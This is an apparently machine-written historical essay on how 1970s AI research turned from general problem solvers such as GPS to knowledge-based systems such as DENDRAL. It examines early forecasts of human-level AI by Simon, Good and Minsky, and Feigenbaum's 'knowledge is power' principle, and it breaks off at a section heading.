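# From General Intelligence to Knowledge-Based Systems: The Shift in 1970s AI and Its Effect on Later Forecasts

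## The first goal of AI and the dates attached to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what takes intelligence in a person. It took shape as a field around 1956, when a small group of researchers held a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Several of the founders wanted a general problem solver, a program that could solve many kinds of problem with one method, and a few of them publicly predicted when machines would match people. In the 1970s, much of the field turned to knowledge-based systems, programs whose performance depends mainly on stored facts and rules about one domain, such as blood infections. Meanwhile, forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI, a machine able to do the range of intellectual work an adult can do, became rare. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original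 sources and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

It is harder to say how far the change of method explains the lack of dates. The answer depends partly on what the early researchers were trying to build and partly on what they had promised, which was often less than later writers report.

### Search, and why it gets out of hand

The early programs treated problem solving as search. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010), a history by a researcher who spent fifty years in the field, illustrates the idea with the eight-puzzle, a three-by-three tray that holds eight numbered tiles and one empty cell. A player might start with the rows 2 8 3, 1 6 4 and 7 _ 5 and want to reach 1 2 3, 8 _ 4 and 7 6 5. A program stores each arrangement as a list of rows. It generates every arrangement one slide away (three in this case), then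 every arrangement one slide away from those, and so on, building a branching tree until it reaches the goal.

The tree for this small puzzle is manageable, but trees for larger problems usually are not. A problem with 10 choices at each of 10 steps has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences, and a machine that checked a million a second would take just under three hours to get through them. With 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and the same machine would take more than three million years. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Real games have even more possibilities. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in *Fortune*, put the number of possible choices in a game of checkers at 10⁴⁰.

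The remedy was to search selectively. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, used the word "heuristic" for a process that "may solve a problem, but offers no guarantees of doing so." Heuristic search uses such rules of thumb to reduce the number of steps it tries. One simple rule for the eight-puzzle is to prefer the arrangement with the fewest tiles out of place. In the example above, four tiles are out of place at the start. Sliding the 6 into the empty cell leaves three out of place, while either of the other two moves leaves five, so the program slides the 6. The puzzle can then be solved in four more moves.

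If a heuristic left only 2 of the 10 choices worth trying at each step, the 20-step problem would shrink from 10²⁰ sequences to about a million, which the machine could try in about one second. But the number of sequences would still grow exponentially with the number of steps. At 60 steps, even with two choices each time, the same machine would need more than 36,000 years. A heuristic may also discard the only path that leads to the answer.

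### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 used heuristic search to prove theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and at least one of its proofs was shorter than the book's. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), dated 30 December 1958, described the program that followed, the General Problem Solver (GPS), whose name reflected its wider ambition.

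GPS added a way of choosing what to try next, which its inventors called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and looks in a table for an operator, an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the conditions for the action do not hold, GPS makes meeting them a new goal and runs the whole procedure on that smaller problem before returning to the first one.

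Nilsson's example is a boy called Sammy, who is at home and should be at school. The difference is his location, which the table pairs with driving. Driving requires a working car, but the battery is dead. GPS therefore sets up the subproblem of getting a working battery, for which the table lists calling a mechanic. That requires a telephone number, which is available. Once the mechanic has got the car started, GPS returns to the original problem, and Sammy gets to school.

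Nothing in the procedure is specific to cars or schools. The same program can search for a proof if it is given a table that pairs differences between logical formulas with the rules that remove them. The technical reason for calling the program "general" was that its method was separate from the task. Newell and Simon also had a psychological reason, since they offered GPS as a theory of how people solve problems, and people evidently use the same mind for many kinds of problem. Newell had come to the idea early. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that as a student he took every class given by the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* tried to teach heuristic reasoning as a method. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein) traces Simon's contribution to his earlier work on how people with limited time and information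 settle for choices that are good enough.

A third ground was more of a hunch. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." If a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, a researcher could isolate them in chess as well as anywhere and apply them to other work. There was some evidence that the methods transferred. Burck reported that Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used the postulates of GPS to analyze how an investment trust officer chose securities, then wrote a program that in several tests predicted the officer's portfolios down to the number of shares.

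Still, for every new kind of problem, someone had to supply a new table of differences showing which actions helped with which differences. The search was general, but it relied on this outside knowledge. A method that assumes so little about its task may also be weak at it, and later researchers emphasized this trade-off between generality and power.

### What Simon forecast

The best-known dates begin with a banquet speech that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The speech made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition." A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable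 aesthetic value." Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

None of these is a forecast of human-level AI. A few lines later, Simon made the broad claim, without a date, that the abilities of machines would grow until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle was "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." Muehlhauser reads the whole passage as a sign that Simon expected highly general systems within a few decades. That is a fair inference from the tone and the surrounding sentences, but Simon did not say so. He also warned his audience that successful examples of heuristic programs were "still very few."

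The speech drew immediate criticism. Bellman, a prominent mathematician at RAND, mocked a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets in his letter *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958): "Never make negative predictions." He also thought it irresponsible to announce machines that think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words meant. Simon and Newell defended their wording in *Reply* (1958), saying they used such words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans."

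Simon still stood by the four predictions when Burck interviewed researchers for *Fortune* in 1964, three years before their deadline. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In an email exchange the following year (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That verdict is hard to reconcile with the ten-year limit unless a forecast's direction matters much more than its timing.

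Simon's other famous sentence is from *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960), where he predicted that by about 1980 machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." The sentence is one step in an argument about jobs, though Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes it, as many others do, as a plain case of overconfidence. Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. A manager who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him if her lead in management is larger. Simon argued that people would likewise keep the work in which machines had the least advantage: handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving that follow no set program, and face-to-face services.

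Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI, but the context supports this reading less than Muehlhauser suggests. Simon's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, which can persist even where machines are better at everything, so it is compatible with a literal reading of "any work". It does rule out the idea that Simon expected machines to have taken over all work by 1980. He also did not say that one machine would do all the work, or at what cost. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) studied a companion essay from the same year, on whether machines would manage the corporation, and judged that Simon's predictions about the division of labor have held up well. The technical claim, however, did not come true by 1980.

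### Good, Minsky and *Life* magazine

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, went further than Simon. He expected machines to pass human ability and then to design better machines, which would bring an "explosion" of progress. Muehlhauser found four successive statements of his:

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so roughly 1972 to 1989 |
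| 1962 | machines that design better machines, and with them an "explosive development in science" | 1978 |
| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | "more probable than not" in the twentieth century |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | "c. 1994 ± 10" |

These forecasts are better than most from the period in one respect, because Good gave ranges and odds. His 1959 guess was also conditional on someone building such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his central date moved sixteen years later.

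Marvin Minsky of MIT made looser forecasts. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." By 1967 he was more certain. He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." "Substantially" is imprecise, but since a generation might be 25 or 30 years, this was a confident forecast of something close to human-level AI by the 1990s. It fits Burck's 1964 report that Minsky thought computers would in many ways be smarter than people in thirty years. Minsky was more guarded about when a machine would be capable of reasonable conversation. He said it might take ten years, or five with hard work, and "if we loaf, we may never have it."

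The most startling date is attributed to Minsky, but he probably never gave it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and added that colleagues found this a little hopeful and asked for fifteen years. Minsky denied having said it. According to histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

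So the remark should not count as a forecast, and we have only Darrach's word for the fifteen years he attributed to the others. Minsky's denial does not show that he was a sceptic. He later recalled that around 1970 he shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981. What Minsky published in 1967 is better evidence of what he believed at the time.

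### How many people gave dates

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how soon human-level AI would come. In a later collection of 65 individual forecasts, only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Those who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it, and Muehlhauser found no poll of researchers earlier than 1972, so nobody can say with confidence what the typical researcher of the 1960s expected.

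Some people expressed doubts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND, which Muehlhauser considers the most substantive critique of the early years. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs and by his own account no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program had learned to beat him, told Burck that machines could not do what enthusiasts hoped until people understood how to instruct them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is harder to classify as a doubter or an enthusiast. Mitchell quotes him in 1961 expecting, within 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction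 fame." Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The two remarks are consistent only if the robot he expected did not have to be very intelligent.

By about 1970, the field had a general goal, a few famous predicted dates from three or four people, and programs that did well on small problems. James Slagle's SAINT, written at MIT, had solved 52 of 54 calculus problems from the institute's freshman examinations. GPS had worked through some logic problems and puzzles. Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion had passed unmet. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey, which *Life* had imagined roaming the moon for months without instructions from Earth, could "barely negotiate straight corridors."

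## DENDRAL and the cost of generality

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had just moved to Stanford, was looking for a scientific problem on which to study how people form hypotheses from data. He wanted an alternative to the puzzles and games that Newell and Simon had mostly used. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, suggested working out the structure of molecules. Lederberg was interested in this problem because he was helping NASA plan instruments to look for life on Mars, and those instruments might find compounds that no library on Earth had cataloged. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) tell this story in *DENDRAL*, a retrospective on the program that resulted.

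DENDRAL is part of the turn away from general problem solvers because its builders first made it as general as its subject allowed, then found this impractical. They published an unusually candid account of why.

### From a spectrum to a structure

A chemical formula lists a molecule's atoms but not how they connect. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and methyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so their total mass cannot distinguish them, as Lederberg notes in *How DENDRAL Was Conceived and Born*. Such molecules are called isomers. To tell them apart, a chemist can use a mass spectrometer, which breaks up a sample's molecules by bombarding them with electrons and then sorts the charged fragments by mass. The output, a mass spectrum, is a kind of bar chart in which the position of each bar, or peak, gives a fragment's mass and the height gives its abundance. Working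 back from the peaks to the molecule takes experience, because some bonds break more easily than others, fragments break again, and atoms sometimes change places.

*Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes a process with three phases: planning, generating candidates and testing them. One of the simpler molecules that DENDRAL identified, 3-hexanone, shows how the phases fit together. It is a ketone, a compound in which a carbon atom in the middle of a chain has a double bond to an oxygen. In 3-hexanone the chain has six carbon atoms, and the oxygen is on the third. Its mass is 100, and its formula, C6H12O, allows 91 different structures.

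The Planner searches the spectrum for signs of a chemical family. A ketone tends to break on one side or the other of its carbon–oxygen pair, which has a mass of 28 and stays with the fragment that the instrument records. Both kinds of fragment include the pair, so their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. For 3-hexanone, the two peaks must sum to 128, and there are peaks at 57 and 71. Other rules look for peaks at 29 and 43, which are the same fragments without the carbon–oxygen pair, and at 72, which comes from a rearrangement that the straight-chain molecule can undergo. The Planner then passes on the ketone group as a fixed unit, which the project called a superatom, along with the masses of the pieces on either side.

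The Structure Generator then uses an algorithm by Lederberg (DENDRAL is short for "dendritic algorithm") to list, without duplicates, every arrangement of a set of atoms that the rules of chemical bonding permit. It would produce all 91 structures for this formula if it had no plan. The plan lets it treat the superatom as a single atom and arrange only the remaining atoms, so it produces one structure.

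The Predictor works in the opposite direction from the Planner. It takes a candidate structure and predicts its spectrum by applying rules about which bonds are likely to break, first to the whole molecule and then to the resulting fragments. The program discards candidates whose predicted spectra conflict with the real one and ranks the rest by fit. For 3-hexanone, there was only one candidate to test, and it was correct.

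DENDRAL still used heuristic search. Its Structure Generator defined a tree of possibilities, as in the eight-puzzle, and its other two parts kept the program from exploring all of it.

### Why the general version broke down

The Planner became so important only because an earlier, more general arrangement had failed. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, a chapter in the sixth volume of *Machine Intelligence*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971) called the Structure Generator and the Predictor "generalists". Either could handle any molecule in what they called the DENDRAL world, which in the chapter meant organic molecules without rings. The Structure Generator contained no knowledge of mass spectrometry, while the Predictor contained as much of the general theory as the project's chemists could supply. In principle these two were enough, because the program could generate every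 candidate and test each one.

The results for amino acids come closest to a trial of that design. For threonine, the rules of bonding allowed 1,758 arrangements of the atoms. General rules about unstable molecules reduced these to 238, a crude check against the spectrum reduced them to 2, and the Predictor ranked the correct one first. It also ranked glycine, alanine and serine first. The results were worse for leucine, the largest of the five, which had roughly 10,000 possible arrangements, 3,275 of them stable. The crude check left 288 candidates, and after testing, the correct structure tied for second.

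The program applied the crude check while it was generating structures. Two carbon atoms, three hydrogens and two oxygens have a combined mass of 59, so if the spectrum had no peak at 59, the program abandoned every structure it would have built from that cluster. The group disparagingly called this "the zero-order theory of mass spectrometry". It happened to suit amino acids but failed on more complex problems.

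The stability rules did not solve the problem in general either. They helped with amino acids because those molecules contain several atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, which can be arranged in many unstable ways. The rules excluded nothing for ketones, ethers and amines, which have only one such atom. Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote that "the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive." For saturated molecules with one oxygen atom, the number of possible structures rises from 7 with four carbon atoms to 989 with ten and more than 11 million with twenty. Even if the Predictor had needed only one second per candidate, the last case would have taken about 132 days.

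To fix this, the team tried applying the Predictor's better theory earlier, testing each partial structure as soon as the generator had built it. This failed, partly because the Predictor was too slow even on partial structures and the generator called it constantly. The theory also worked best at the ends of a molecule, while the generator started in the middle and built outwards, so the theory was almost no use at the top of the tree, where pruning would have saved the most work. Buchanan and colleagues give an example of how much a group's surroundings matter. A two-carbon ethyl group next to a ketone's carbon–oxygen pair produces a strong peak at mass 29, but if the same group is next to the oxygen of an ether, the theory predicts no peak there.

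The DENDRAL team also considered a strategy modeled on GPS. The program would start from one candidate structure, compare its predicted spectrum with the real one, and change the structure to reduce the difference. Chemists found this attractive because it somewhat resembled how they worked, but they could not explain how they measured progress. A change that removed one difference might well introduce another, so the program could go in circles. Chemists also sometimes moved a group of atoms in a way that temporarily made the fit worse, then finished the problem in a few steps. A method that reduces differences at every step would miss that route. The team did not build this version, so these objections were not tested by experiment. They are still fairly specific, and they apply to means-ends analysis itself, which needs a table of differences that nobody could write for this problem.

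### Rules for one family at a time

DENDRAL succeeded by extracting as much as possible from the spectrum before the search began, using rules that took little computing and applied to one chemical family. Buchanan and colleagues report that about three-quarters of a second of planning saved ten minutes or more of computing in the later stages.

The ketone results show the effect clearly because the stability rules made no difference there, so the Planner did all the pruning. For 4-nonanone, it cut 1,936 possible structures to 4, and the Predictor ranked the correct one first. Across twelve ketones, the program tested at most seven candidates for each and always ranked the correct structure first, although it tied with others in two cases.

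That record calls for some caution because, in an earlier publication, DENDRAL had excluded the correct structure for two of the twelve, and the team had since changed the rules. This was normal practice. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the builders revised the planning rules for a family until they gave correct results on all the spectra available for it. The ketone results therefore show that a compact set of rules could fit the known spectra of a family, which was useful to know given how untidy the theory was. They are weaker evidence of how the program would do on a ketone its builders had never seen.

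The team also compared the program with people by giving a few spectra to graduate students and a postdoctoral fellow. On one, the program found the right structure, one student narrowed the answer to two candidates and another to four, and the fellow missed it. On another, the program missed the right structure, while the fellow included it as one of two equally likely candidates. The program took two to five minutes per problem, compared with fifteen to forty for the chemists. Some mass spectroscopists concluded that it performed as well as students and postdoctoral fellows within its narrow area, but Buchanan and colleagues conceded that these judges were sympathetic, and the test included too few problems to support a much stronger conclusion.

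The rules took a lot of work to obtain. Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry at Stanford, assigned chemists from his laboratory to the project, and one of them, Alan Duffield, worked with Bruce Buchanan almost daily. Buchanan and colleagues reconstruct a typical session. The chemist explains that four processes account for all the important peaks in the spectra of ketones, and the programmer, who knows little chemistry, turns them into code. They test the rules on real spectra and find that ketones with a one-carbon methyl group on one side are exceptions, because a break on that side leaves a much weaker peak than the chemist expected. They then revise the rules and test them again. For ethers, the team copied the elaborate hierarchy of subgroups used for ketones, found that it did not work, and had to start over. Getting past the first misunderstandings and counterexamples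 for one family of compounds typically took weeks.

### Fourteen million amines

Amines came next and were harder. Their key atom, nitrogen, forms three bonds, while oxygen forms two. Feigenbaum and colleagues judged the planning methods that had worked for ketones and ethers "grossly inadequate" for amines, so they made two changes. First, they gave the Planner larger superatoms, each with its own list of features to check in the spectrum. There were 31 of these superatoms for amines. A chemist had listed 30 and believed the list was complete, until a program that enumerated the possibilities found one more. Second, they added data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how a sample responds to magnetic fields. From an NMR spectrum, the program could often infer how many methyl groups a molecule had and how many of them were attached to the nitrogen.

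The largest case in the 1971 chapter is an amine with the formula C20H43N. A few others show how far it was typical:

| Amine | Possible structures | Left by the mass-spectrum rules | Left when NMR data are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di-n-heptylamine, C14H31N | 48,865 | 646 | 1 |
| Tri-n-pentylamine, C15H33N | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| N-methyl-bis-2-ethylhexylamine, C17H37N | 830,219 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine, C20H43N | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

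The reduction from more than 14 million structures to one is less of a triumph for expert knowledge than it sounds. The rules for the mass spectrum cut the number of candidates only by a factor of about 11, to over a million. The NMR data, with the rules for reading them, cut it by a further factor of more than a million.

For this molecule it is easy to see why. In a saturated molecule without rings, every branch of carbon atoms ends in a methyl group. C20H43N has three methyl groups, two of them directly on the nitrogen. That leaves eighteen carbon atoms and only one free end, so they must form a single unbranched chain. Anyone who knows the formula and those two facts about the methyl groups can draw the structure without looking at the mass spectrum. The program needed knowledge to get the methyl count from the NMR data, but it also had a measurement it had previously lacked, so the case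 cannot show what knowledge achieves by itself.

Tri-n-pentylamine is a better example for that purpose, because the mass-spectrum rules alone cut 124,906 structures to 40, a factor of about 3,000, without data from a second instrument. The power of the rules evidently varied widely from one molecule to another. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledged the "impotence" of the mass spectrum alone in many of these problems, and added that human experts did no better, and perhaps worse.

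The speed figures need similar care. The amine problems took about half a second each on average, while a typical ketone or ether had taken a few minutes. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that, for amines, the program's specialized methods could be as much as 30,000 times as fast as its most general ones. At that ratio, a half-second problem would take the general methods a little over four hours. Some of the gain may again have come from the extra data, since the specialized methods for amines included the NMR rules.

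The slow version of DENDRAL already contained the general theory of mass spectrometry in its Predictor, and the generate-and-test procedure applied that theory to every candidate. The improvement changed the form of the knowledge and the point at which the program used it. Feigenbaum and colleagues described the change as a move from "first principles" to "cookbook recipes". Dietterich and Bennett, two computer scientists who later sketched a theory of such improvements, called the general technique test incorporation, in which a programmer moves information from the test into the generator so that the program never produces most of the bad candidates. DENDRAL is strong evidence that knowledge in the right form and the right place can make a slow search practical, but it did not compare a program that had knowledge with one that had none.

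### Generality against power

Before the amine results appeared, Feigenbaum (1968) had drawn a broader lesson in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of themes in the field's second decade. He proposed "a kind of 'law of nature'" for problem-solving programs: the wider the range of problems a program could handle, the less power it had. By power he meant how often and how efficiently the program found solutions, and he held that it rose with the amount of task-specific information. A year later Newell, despite having spent a decade on GPS, wrote of "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power."

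Feigenbaum relied on a survey of existing programs, which seemed to follow the pattern, and he thought common sense pointed the same way. This evidence is suggestive but loose, because the programs differed in many respects besides their generality. Newell's argument was closer to a proof. Every condition added to the statement of a problem is one more thing that a method can exploit. For example, a method for ketones can assume that the molecule contains a carbon–oxygen pair, which a method for all molecules cannot, so it can look straight away for two peaks that sum to the total mass plus 28. Newell's reasoning establishes that a specialized method has more to work with, but not how much this helps in practice, for which DENDRAL could provide figures.

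Those numbers came from a single program, and Feigenbaum and colleagues defined generality only as breadth within the DENDRAL world. Their most general method worked for every molecule without rings, a far narrower aim than that of GPS. They noted that the history of GPS would influence any discussion of generality, whatever they said about it, and approached the comparison "with some caution".

By 1970, DENDRAL had solved hundreds of problems. Its developers considered it an expert on some families of molecules, even compared with the best human performance. For all other families, "i.e., most of chemistry," they wrote that it performed "as a novice, or worse." DENDRAL's Planner could interpret spectra only for saturated, ringless molecules that contained one key group of atoms.

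### The big switch and its default position

If specialists are strong and generalists weak, a general problem solver might be a large collection of specialists, one for each area, with a switch that selects the right one. George Ernst and Newell had called this the "big switch hypothesis" in 1969. Human expertise seems to offer some support for it. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well, and even very capable people solve problems rather poorly outside their specialties.

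Feigenbaum and colleagues left open the general question of how to set the switch, but DENDRAL had a small switch at the front of the Planner, with a position for each chemical family. Sometimes a chemist told the program which family to assume. Otherwise it worked by trial and error. It assumed a key atom, such as nitrogen, called the specialist rules for amines, and checked their superatoms against the spectrum. If none passed, it assumed a different atom. This was still search, but over a handful of families instead of millions of structures. It is far from clear that the same method would work for a switch that had to choose between chess, chemistry and everything else.

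DENDRAL's switch also had a default position. If there was no specialist for a family, the program fell back on the Structure Generator and the Predictor. Feigenbaum and colleagues called the default "perhaps the most important position" and concluded that DENDRAL pointed to a synthesis of the two extremes. The specialists worked as planners for the general process rather than replacing it, supplying constraints on its search. Both used the same internal representation of molecules so that the specialists' plans could guide the general process.

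Their results support some parts of this better than others. In most of the amine problems, the plan with NMR data determined the answer completely, and they acknowledged that the general search was then unnecessary. In the families without a specialist, where the default mattered most, the program performed like a novice. The general process therefore let DENDRAL attempt a wider range of problems, and the case for its importance depends on how much one values an attempt over none.

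The second part of the synthesis is more interesting as an idea about general intelligence. Because it took weeks to draw rules out of a chemist, the team wrote a program to produce them, the Planning Rule Generator. Its designers chose part of the theory of mass spectrometry, and the program enumerated the possible superatoms for a family of compounds and deduced from the theory which peaks each should produce. It produced rules for amines, ethers, alcohols and two families of sulfur compounds, and DENDRAL used them in the runs that Feigenbaum and colleagues reported. For one sulfur compound, di-n-heptyl thioether, the mass spectrum reduced the possible structures from 38,322 to 153, and adding NMR data left only one.

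A program derived the specialist rules behind the amine results from a general theory that chemists had supplied, rather than taking the rules directly from a chemist. Feigenbaum and colleagues explained this with a distinction borrowed from programming. A program can apply a general theory directly to each problem, in "execute mode", which is slow. Or it can use the theory once, in "compile mode", to build a fast routine for a whole class of problems, which is worthwhile if those problems will come up often enough. They saw a parallel with Simon's observation, in his 1960 book, that organizations develop standard procedures for recurring decisions and save their general problem solving for new ones.

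The tradeoff between generality and power is therefore less strict than a law of nature. It holds within any single method, but a system that can turn a general theory into specialized rules may have a good deal of both. The Planning Rule Generator was a very limited example, since people still chose which part of the theory to use and it covered only one kind of molecule. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, tried to find the rules from data.

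Later accounts emphasized specialized knowledge instead. In a note in the Stanford archives, Feigenbaum described the 1971 chapter as the first publication of the generalization, drawn from the DENDRAL data, that "knowledge is power." Lindsay and colleagues, who included everyone who wrote the chapter, said in 1993 that DENDRAL's builders had given up the search for general principles of problem solving in favor of specific knowledge of a special problem. That describes the Planner fairly, but it omits the default position on the switch and most of what the chapter had proposed about building specialists from general theory. Lindsay and colleagues did grant that DENDRAL's success, at a time when general systems were failing, had "attracted attention" but had not settled which approach was better.

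## The argument that knowledge matters more than method

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum generalized the lesson of DENDRAL to other intelligent programs. He wrote that a program's power to solve problems is "primarily a consequence of the specialist's knowledge employed by the agent" and "only very secondarily" a matter of how general or powerful its inference method is. Programs therefore had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor." AI researchers came to call this the knowledge principle.

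Feigenbaum had learned AI from the people he was now arguing against. As an undergraduate at Carnegie in January 1956, he heard Simon tell a class of six that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum recalled taking home a computer manual that Simon had handed out and reading it until dawn. He stayed at Carnegie for his doctorate under Simon.

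Feigenbaum also wrote in the 1977 essay that much expert knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice that no textbook records. An expert cannot simply recite it, he argued, because he "knows more than he is aware of knowing," so someone else has to draw it out by working through many specific problems with him. Feigenbaum called this work knowledge engineering. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, had called DENDRAL "epistemological engineering" in 1968, and Feigenbaum shortened the phrase to make it easier to pronounce. If Feigenbaum was right about expertise, the hard part of building a capable program was getting the knowledge.

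His case for the principle has three premises. First, people, the best general problem solvers we know, are "weak and shallow" outside their specialties. Second, expertise transfers little from one field to another. Third, the right knowledge can narrow a search that is too large for a general method, as it had in DENDRAL.

### How well the premises hold

Feigenbaum presented people's weakness outside their specialty as something anyone could observe, and gave no measurements. Whether people are weak in this sense depends on what they are compared with. A chess master reads mass spectra badly compared with a chemist, but he can follow a story, change a tire and find out whom to ask when he is stuck, which makes him enormously capable compared with a 1970s program. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971), an account of work at the MIT Artificial Intelligence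 Laboratory, Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that any six-year-old understood more about time, space, causing, wanting and owning than any of their programs did. An expert's standard was the right one for a program meant to help chemists, but it is a poor guide to how much general ability people have, or how much a machine could have.

The premise about transfer is also less secure than it looks. Few chess masters are expert algebraists, but that may only be because each skill takes years to acquire. The principle requires that mastering one field be little help in learning another, and Feigenbaum gave no evidence for that. The usual examples concern what experts can do in a field they have never studied rather than how quickly they could learn it. Lederberg, who devised DENDRAL's structure-listing algorithm, was a geneticist and so an apparent exception, though one very able scientist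 proves little either way.

The premise that knowledge reduces search has the best evidence, and not only from chemistry. SAINT, Slagle's calculus program, had a basic set of integration formulas and searched for ways to combine them. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (Goldstein and Papert, 1977) reports that by 1977, programs based on a design by Joel Moses had enough knowledge of calculus to find an integral without any search, though this may depend on how orderly calculus is.

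But adding knowledge can also make a search worse. Minsky and Papert described how general theorem-proving programs, which tried to deduce an answer from a set of statements, failed on advanced theorems when they had too little knowledge and on easy questions when they had too much. A program that tries combining every pair of statements has 4,950 pairs to try if it starts with 100 statements and 499,500 if it starts with 1,000, and most of those pairs don't help it reach an answer. Facts reduce a search only if the program can also identify which ones are relevant to the problem.

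It is unclear whether knowing when to use a fact counts as knowledge or as method. Minsky and Papert thought it premature to draw a sharp line between knowing how to solve a problem and having a procedure that solves it. In 1987 Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat took a broad view of knowledge, arguing that even a search method may be something the problem solver already knows. Under that definition the knowledge principle is hard to dispute but has little content, because method has become a kind of knowledge.

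On the narrower definition, the claim is empirical, and testing it would require varying the knowledge and the method separately. The closest example in the 1977 essay is PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. Its builders took the inference engine (the procedure that draws conclusions from stored rules) from MYCIN, a program for infectious diseases, and gave it new rules. The new rules plainly made the difference between the two programs, but the same method worked in both domains, so PUFF is also modest evidence for the value of a general method. Nobody compared PUFF with a program that had the same rules and a better method.

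### From one view to a principle

Feigenbaum supported the principle by quoting a passage from the 1971 chapter on DENDRAL. The passage describes general problem solvers as "too weak to be used as the basis for building high-performance systems," then gives the argument about chess masters and the limits of human expertise. Feigenbaum said the passage was how his group had addressed the issue in its first major summary of results.

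The chapter itself is more balanced. Feigenbaum and colleagues presented the passage as one extreme view of problem solving, then proposed a synthesis of specialists and a general process. The summary at the front of the memo version mentions a "symbiotic relationship" between generality and expertness, and a design for a general problem solver. The quotation in the 1977 essay hints at this context, since one of its sentences begins "In this view, the expert is the specialist." But in the essay Feigenbaum left out the synthesis, called the passage "this belief", and wrote that later evidence from his laboratory "and all others" had only confirmed it.

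Feigenbaum was therefore now saying that the group had always held the position it described in 1971. His firmer stance was partly reasonable. His group and others had since built programs that performed at an expert's level in several areas of science and medicine, which gave much more support to the claim that knowledge was enough for strong performance in a narrow domain. But those successes had little bearing on the part he dropped, because a series of good specialist programs does not show that a program with wider aims could do without a general process to connect them.

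His audience had changed too. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 people usually said DENDRAL sounded like good chemistry and asked what it had to do with AI. That question gave the DENDRAL group a reason to explain what its work meant for general problem solving. Ten years later he could quote Goldstein and Papert, from a rival laboratory, announcing "a shift in paradigm" toward knowledge. This change may help explain why he no longer bothered with the synthesis, though he did not say so.

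### The turn to knowledge at MIT

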